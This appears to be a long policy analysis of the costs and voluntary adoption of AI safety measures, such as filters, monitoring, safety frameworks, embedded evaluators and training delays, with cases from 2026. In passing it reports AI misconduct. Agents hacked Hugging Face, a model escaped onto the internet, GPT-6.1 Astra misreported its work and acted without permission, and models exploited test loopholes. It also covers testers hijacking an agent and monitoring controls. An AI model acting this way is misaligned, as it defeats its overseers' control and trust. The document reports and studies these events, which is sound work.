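The earlier example of a developer with $1 billion in training costs and $4 billion in serving costs shows how much a cheaper filter could save. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and every row includes $10 million for evaluations.

| Filter | Share of serving monitored | Filter cost | Monitoring cost | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | A quarter | 948 | 200 | 1,158 | 23% |
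| 5% | A quarter | 200 | 200 | 410 | 8% |
| 1% | A quarter | 40 | 200 | 250 | 5% |
| 1% | All | 40 | 800 | 850 | 17% |

The cheaper filter cuts the overhead from 23 to 5 per cent, but extending monitoring from a quarter of serving to all of it raises the overhead to 17 per cent. For the small developer considered earlier, the cheaper filter cuts the overhead only from 37 to 26 per cent, because the evaluations still cost $10 million.

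Each safety measure may get cheaper, but more capable models may need more measures, in more places. This is the main reply to the optimistic view that engineering will lower the total cost. If the cost of each measure halved every year while the number of measures doubled, the total would stay the same.

Recent history partly supports this reply. Anthropic reported its 1 per cent filter in January 2026, and by August OpenAI had a 20 per cent monitoring overhead. The filter and the monitoring address different dangers, so progress on one does little to reduce the need for the other.

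Other kinds of misuse can also be harder to filter than chemical weapons. Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, but requests for help with hacking closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 per cent of short, harmless questions about security. A filter for hacking may therefore have to send more traffic to the costly check, refuse more legitimate customers or miss more attacks than a filter for chemical weapons.

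Attackers also adapt. Further testing exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's first filter, and fixing them made the filter 50 per cent more expensive before other improvements brought the cost down. Costs could also rise if, as Leike warns, today's alignment methods stop working on more capable models, because a developer would then have to replace a cheap, mature method with a new one.

A new measure often starts out expensive because its developer built it in a hurry. Staging could also reduce the cost of monitoring. In the last row of the table, if a nearly free first check passed on only a tenth of the traffic, monitoring would cost about $80 million instead of $800 million, and the total overhead would fall to 3 per cent. But the first check would miss some misbehaviour, and the error rates for auto mode suggest that it could miss a good deal.

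The fourth premise therefore fails for misuse filters, at least at large companies, where their cost fell more than twentyfold in a year. It may still hold for safety overheads as a whole, because more capable models have brought new overheads while engineers work on reducing the old ones.

A lower cost can also make a mandate easier to agree on without making it unnecessary. In the two-firm game, if the cost fell from 20 to 10, neither firm would adopt the safety measure voluntarily, but both would then gain from a binding rule.

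## How widely and how quickly safety measures have spread

The adoption lag of a safety measure is the time from its first public demonstration to its routine use by a developer. Anthropic took less than four months to move its filter against weapons misuse from a research paper to a commercial product, while OpenAI took at least two years to do the same with training on human feedback. Short lags would weaken the case for a mandate, but the start and end dates are hard to establish, and many developers never adopt a given measure.

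### Dating adoption

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, in September 2019, and made InstructGPT, which was trained with it, the default on its API in January 2022. The lag was about four and a half years from the 2017 work, or a little over two from GPT-2. Counting from 2017 fits the definition better, but counting from 2019 is fairer to OpenAI, because in 2017 there was hardly a product that the method could have improved.

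The end of the lag, when a company adopts a measure, is no easier to date. OpenAI's customers had been trying InstructGPT for more than a year before it became the default. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers at the end of January 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers against weapons misuse that May. But it ran the second generation on live traffic in December 2025, a month before publishing the method, so that lag was negative if a trial counts as use. Outsiders can usually date a paper or an announcement, but they rarely know when a company began applying a measure to every model that needs it, especially models that the public never sees.

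A company that publishes a safety framework has promised to follow it, but only other evidence can show whether the company tests its models as the framework describes.

The average adoption lag can mislead because it includes only the developers that adopted a measure. If three out of ten developers adopt a measure within a year and the other seven never do, the average lag is still under a year. The number of developers that have not adopted a measure therefore matters as much as how quickly the others did.

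### Six measures compared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Four more joined later. The table covers these frameworks and five other measures. No law required any of the six when a developer first adopted it.

| Measure | Early use | Later adopters | Known gaps | Legal duty since |
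|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; twelve companies by late 2025 | Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories, including Mistral; DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign | California, January 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | OpenAI, for GPT-4, by March 2023 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by 2024 | DeepSeek described none when it released R1 in January 2025 | European Union, August 2025 |
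| Filters against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Developers of open-weight models cannot make users keep a filter | None |
| External testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, by March 2023 | Google, by 2025 | DeepSeek described none for R1 | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| Safety report at launch | OpenAI, for GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic and Google, 2023 | Google's came weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; xAI released Grok 4 without one | California, January 2026 |
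| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026, with narrower access | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia have promised only an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

Some later adopters may have been preparing for these laws, so only the earliest frameworks were clearly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs more than two years before California's requirement took effect.

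A safety framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if it finds them. ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models* describes the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023. It covered four kinds of risk: hacking, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, and release it only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

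Ratings like these depend on dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were biology experts and students. Half could use the internet and other ordinary sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. By late 2024 such tests were much larger. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes an Anthropic employee launching a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack into simulated targets, as part of thousands of tests the company ran that October.

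Governments joined the external testing in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American and British AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary agreements. The testers got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, which was consistent with earlier research on other models. Anthropic released the model before the institutes published their findings. Developers still decide how to respond to the results of such tests.

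Some external testing also protects the developer's own customers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and took over the computer session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI would probably have paid to learn about the flaws, so the government was in effect giving it a free service. The same agreements cover tests of safeguards against biological misuse, which mainly benefit other people.

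Outside testers often work under terms set by the company, which can control what the public learns even when it allows a technically deep test. The nonprofit METR, which measures what frontier models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it more access than customers get, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

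The same few companies appear throughout the table. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. Because the exercise was not tied to a product launch, it covered models that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. Each company again approved what private information METR could disclose about it.

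In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI called this a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Both companies had already released the models, so neither risked delaying a launch.

Open-weight developers can't keep a filter on a model once users have downloaded it, but they can still test the model before release and publish the results. OpenAI did both when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and METR reviewed its testing method. DeepSeek said nothing about dangerous capabilities when it released R1, but publishing the weights didn't prevent it from reporting on them.

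### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of model weights. Nine more joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

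The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. Because developers have strong commercial reasons to stop anyone stealing their models, the most likely explanation for the low scores is that the scoring depends on what companies disclose. A company can guard its weights well and say little about how, because the details would help a thief. The scores for this commitment are better evidence of secrecy than of neglect, though it is hard to tell the two apart from outside.

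The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required a document. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

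The last figure bears on cost, because the best-scoring company could have raised its score from 35 to 52 per cent without inventing anything. At least one competitor had already written each of the missing practices into its own framework. The standard is open to dispute, since the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and a nuclear operator has decades of accident data that an AI company lacks. But readers who discount the absolute scores can still use the comparison between companies.

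The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people.

Some of the evidence behind these grades comes from the companies. In a survey answer published in July (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and reported giving testers both early versions and final launch candidates. The index's November summary (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one arrangement in which outside evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed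 and possibly redacted the text.

Counting adopters also doesn't show how well a measure works. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore run the same evaluations every year and keep its place in the table, but learn less from them each time.

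### Promises that shrank

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months later, when Jan Leike, who led it with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

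The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of compute while OpenAI's total was growing quickly. If the total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2 per cent of it. According to Fortune's sources, the team did not receive even the promised amount.

A few months later, according to The Decoder, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures. This was a larger commitment than the original pledge because it applied to all of the company's computing resources. But the original pledge was for long-term research, while "safety measures" could include monitoring, filters and other work on current products. OpenAI could therefore keep the second pledge in full without restoring what the superalignment team had lost.

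In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

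Both accounts could be true. Software can run thousands of standard tests overnight, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to mean fewer tests. Automation helps less with the kind of work the GPT-4 tester described, in which an expert probes a new model for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. A few months before the Financial Times report, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company could easily persuade itself to cut testing "a little bit short" to keep up with its rivals.

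Developers have also published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said the first version was an experimental release. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. These delays matter because a customer or regulator who wants to know about a danger needs the report before the model is in wide use.

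A company can also keep its framework but change the contents. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for research instead of a category it tracks. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

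OpenAI did some of this to concentrate on risks that were plausible, measurable and severe, and it also made its safeguards for biological and chemical risks more specific. The clause about rivals is harder to defend on safety grounds, because one company's dangerous model does not make another's harmless. The clause is what the argument from competition would lead us to expect, though, and OpenAI was unusually candid in telling rivals in advance that it may not keep its safeguards if they drop theirs.

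### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI made new promises after the Hugging Face hack. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. He also wrote that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" but that he considered them worth it.

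Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. These steps are voluntary, and they are less demanding than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company can hire an auditor without providing a desk, a badge or access to its internal messages.

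Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR the promised access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

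METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, these can cover incidents and safety practices as well as the models' risks. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined areas, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

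Both companies had first wanted different terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors and gave each a separate task.

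| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
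| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these details come from the newsletter writer thezvi's account of the agreements. He welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assignments are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An employee on the risk team would face neither of the first two limits and could at least notice a breach of the rules.

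Access to staff is also disputed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That protection is useful, but an employee with a complaint about managers would probably hesitate to make it under these rules.

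Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face hack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. As former employees in a dispute with the company, the researchers aren't neutral, but the published terms support their main point.

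OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo's findings can't be redacted merely because they are unfavourable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. The four agreements appear to comply with the Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, but they fall short of what Altman had promised seventeen days before it.

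The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had six days in total at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Apollo's six people will have four months on site, which is still short but makes a more careful study possible.

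Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes independence a problem. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back, and neither company has to change its plans because of a report. Before OpenAI selected it, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

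Amodei's promise led a rival, OpenAI, to promise the same thing at once, as would happen in the version of the two-firm game where each firm wants to match the other. But OpenAI's commitment was closer to his in wording than in the access it gave evaluators. OpenAI faced no penalty for the difference, and the public could see it only because both companies published their terms. Without the published terms, the record would show only that two leading developers adopted embedded evaluators in 2026.

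### Whether cheap measures spread further

Cheaper safety measures appear to have spread further. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which cost little more than staff time and some legal advice. Far fewer run filters on their traffic, and only two have outside evaluators working on their premises.

Cheaper measures do not always spread faster. A safety report costs little to produce if the company has already tested the model, since most of the contents exist, yet Google published one late and xAI launched without one. Anthropic's first filter was expensive, but concern about biological misuse led the company to put classifiers in a product within months. A developer whose models are too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon does not need such a filter, so counting it as a non-adopter would be misleading.

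Embedded evaluators also show how hard it is to measure cost. Six desks and six laptops are a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about exposing trade secrets. Outsiders who can publish may also find something that delays a product or ends up in a lawsuit. Embedded evaluators would be among the measures in the table that need the least compute, but they would cause the greatest loss of secrecy and control.

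The comparison is also complicated by how long each measure has existed. Companies have had three years to write frameworks and only a few months to admit embedded evaluators. If ten companies have evaluators on site by 2029, the present gap in adoption will have been due more to the measures' ages than to their costs. The law has also begun to require some of the cheaper measures, which will widen their lead for reasons unrelated to cost.

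Six measures are too few to separate these explanations. Adoption would have to track cost almost perfectly before we could confidently rule out chance, and it doesn't. The six cases also aren't independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the first adopters nearly every time. One firm's founder, investors or recent scandal can therefore affect half the entries in the table.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that cost affects how thoroughly a company carries out a measure. OpenAI kept testing its models but, according to the Financial Times, gave testers days instead of months. It kept a promise of 20 per cent of compute but changed what the compute was for. It brought in outside assessors but withheld access to Slack. In each case, OpenAI could still say it had the measure, but it used a less demanding version. Simply counting adopters would miss these differences and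 overstate voluntary uptake of the measures that are most burdensome to do well.

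## Delaying training and release

A developer can also postpone training a model, using it internally or releasing it until the safeguards are ready. Delaying a release probably burdens a developer more than any other safety measure, because it holds up everything that depends on the new model. It is therefore a hard test for the claim that companies accept only safety measures with minor burdens. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026, some for days and others for months.

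### What a delay costs

A developer that delays a new model loses sales and part of its lead over rivals, and its researchers have to work without the model in the meantime. The developer recovers some of the loss by putting the idle chips and staff to other work.

The effect of a delay on a developer's lead over its rivals is the easiest to estimate. On 30 November 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is 46 per cent of a three-month lead and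 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months.

The company may not lose all of that time. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in his notes to the essay that smaller research projects had continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If they recovered two of the six weeks, the net delay would be four weeks, or 31 per cent of a three-month lead.

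Lost sales are harder to estimate, because customers go on paying for the older models. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised that by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $775 million, nearly 80 times the $10 million that the developer in the earlier example spent on evaluations. The cost could be higher for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 45 per cent from the previous quarter. If all that growth came from new models, a company that stayed six weeks behind schedule would earn about 16 per cent less at any given time.

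Anthropic also has to pay for a lot of computing capacity whatever it earns. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October, the company warned that slow growth could strain its finances because its revenue depends largely on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts one agreement, with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Six weeks of that capacity would cost about $4.3 billion, though Anthropic could probably still use most of it during a delay to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

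Each week of delay holds back more research as AI speeds up the work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a week's delay loses as much progress as a two-week delay would have the year before. The estimate is uncertain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI.

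Keeping a finished model out of research for a short time sets a developer back much less, since researchers still have the previous model. Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before it let a newly trained frontier model help develop more capable successors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the restriction does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. During the wait, researchers would lose 1.4 days' work at the old pace if the new model would make them 10 per cent more productive, and 14 days' work if it would double their productivity.

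### The delays of 2026

Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could still choose to delay a model.

Six later or overlapping delays are on record.

| What the company delayed | Length | Main reason it gave |
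|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, by mid-August | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from late September | A model got round limits on internet access |
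| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher safety standard |

Mythos's delay is the longest with an end date. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei defended the decision in an October post on X, writing that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He made this estimate months after the decision, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

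In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so the company also decided in August to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required.

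OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, so other research waited longer. By 1 September it had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released Astra within days of that post.

A second escape led to the next pause. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Such a system could make future pauses less disruptive, because a company that can stop one job quickly has less reason to stop all of them.

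OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to recover part of its investment by reusing the base model for later versions of GPT-6.

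In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it did not estimate how much revenue it would lose as a result.

Before its November delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur, it was moving more than 100 others alongside the delay, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters that make model weights harder to steal.

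The delay probably reduces how much pretraining work is lost when staff are reassigned. Pretraining specialists have less to do before a large run starts, so moving them to security work for six weeks disrupts pretraining less than it would in the middle of the run. Keeping them there after January would disrupt it more.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse. Scripps News reports that Amodei referred to "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but gives no dollar figure.

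The pause had little immediate effect on what Anthropic could sell. Tech Trenches points out that the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Delaying a general release costs a company less just after it has updated its main products than just before.

### Rivals, customers and investors

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. That ranking matters to Anthropic because coding is one of its most important markets. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the company's share of business spending on AI coding at 54 per cent. But Google's launches came before Amodei's essay, so they don't show that Google took advantage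 of the announcement.

Meta's record is mixed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but had also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Chinese competition also makes waiting more costly, because customers who can run a good model themselves may not wait for a better one. By July, a Chinese developer had released Kimi K3 with open weights. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, who leads strategic forecasting at OpenAI, thought such models could undermine the business model of the leading laboratories. The Chinese response to Amodei's first pacing essay, in September, was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the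 state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

A shorter lead doesn't immediately mean fewer customers. PitchBook estimates that an advantage on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Companies have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it involves more than choosing another model. Leike thought customers could switch easily through a programming interface. Both may be right about different customers, since a business that has built a tool deeply into its systems can tolerate a delay that would send a casual user elsewhere.

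Anthropic seems able to hold back a strong model and still grow. According to its accounts, its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which was 45 per cent more than in the second. That puts revenue at about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so it more than doubled while Anthropic was withholding Mythos. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, so we can't determine from the accounts what the delay cost.

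Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, after the hold on Mythos had ended and before the postponed pretraining run was due to start. thezvi attributes the slowdown to other problems, including Fable's data retention rules, dissatisfaction with several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Some also claim that summer reduces demand. thezvi says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same quarter that OpenAI paused its training, which gives little reason to think that customers punished OpenAI for pausing.

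Share prices are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and fell to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. A general sell-off in AI shares could explain some of the fall. The company had also disclosed its pretraining delay in the October prospectus, so investors knew about it before trading began.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay was published. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The rise therefore can't be attributed to the essay, but it is evidence against any claim that investors responded to the longer delay with a large sell-off.

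None of the delays so far has led to a clear loss of customers or market value, but it is too early to conclude that the November one did little commercial harm. Postponing pretraining leaves existing products on sale, so the effect should appear when customers would otherwise have received the next model. If a rival has a better model by then, the loss could be considerable.

### Do companies accept only cheap measures?

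Companies' voluntary record can be read as showing that they adopt safety measures only when the cost is trivial. More companies have published frameworks and reports than have adopted costly filters, and companies have weakened several of their promises. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge supports this reading, because it came just as AI systems were becoming capable enough to make the pledge expensive to keep.

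The delays are strong evidence against the claim, taken literally. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic postponed a training run it considered important to its lead. Neither step was trivial, even if the companies' accounts exaggerate what they gave up.

Some of the delays also benefited the developer itself by giving it time to protect its weights better. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, which included misreporting what it had done, would have troubled customers as well as the public. According to thezvi, Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

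The delayed release of Mythos is better evidence that a developer will pay for other people's safety. Most customers would gain little from stopping someone else's misuse of the model, yet Anthropic kept it from general release for about four months. The company's reputation, legal risks and relations with governments would also have mattered, and it had publicly said the model was dangerous. Still, the delay is hard to reconcile with the view that developers will pay only for safety measures that cost almost nothing.

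The delays can also be read as short reactions to trouble by companies that wanted binding rules. The description of them as short reactions to trouble is mostly right. OpenAI's two full pauses totalled 25 days, though its largest reinforcement learning run waited longer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He meant a wider slowdown, but six weeks is only 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

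Incidents prompted some of the delays. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face hack and again after the September escape. It also slowed Astra because of test results, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release. Those decisions show that an internal test can be enough to slow or cancel a model. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's latest delay, although the summer's breaches had changed the discussion across the industry.

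The companies have taken different positions on regulation, at least in the past. Inc. Russia reported in July that OpenAI opposed direct state regulation of AI models and preferred to let independent industry organisations check them. In September, Reuters reported that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper presented its guidelines as an early version of a framework that OpenAI was still developing.

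On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body in their statement. A general call for limits commits a company to much less than a specific legal duty would.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and argued that a single careless company could endanger the public even if most followed good standards. His proposals for Congress include a legally required waiting period before developers use new models to help build their successors.

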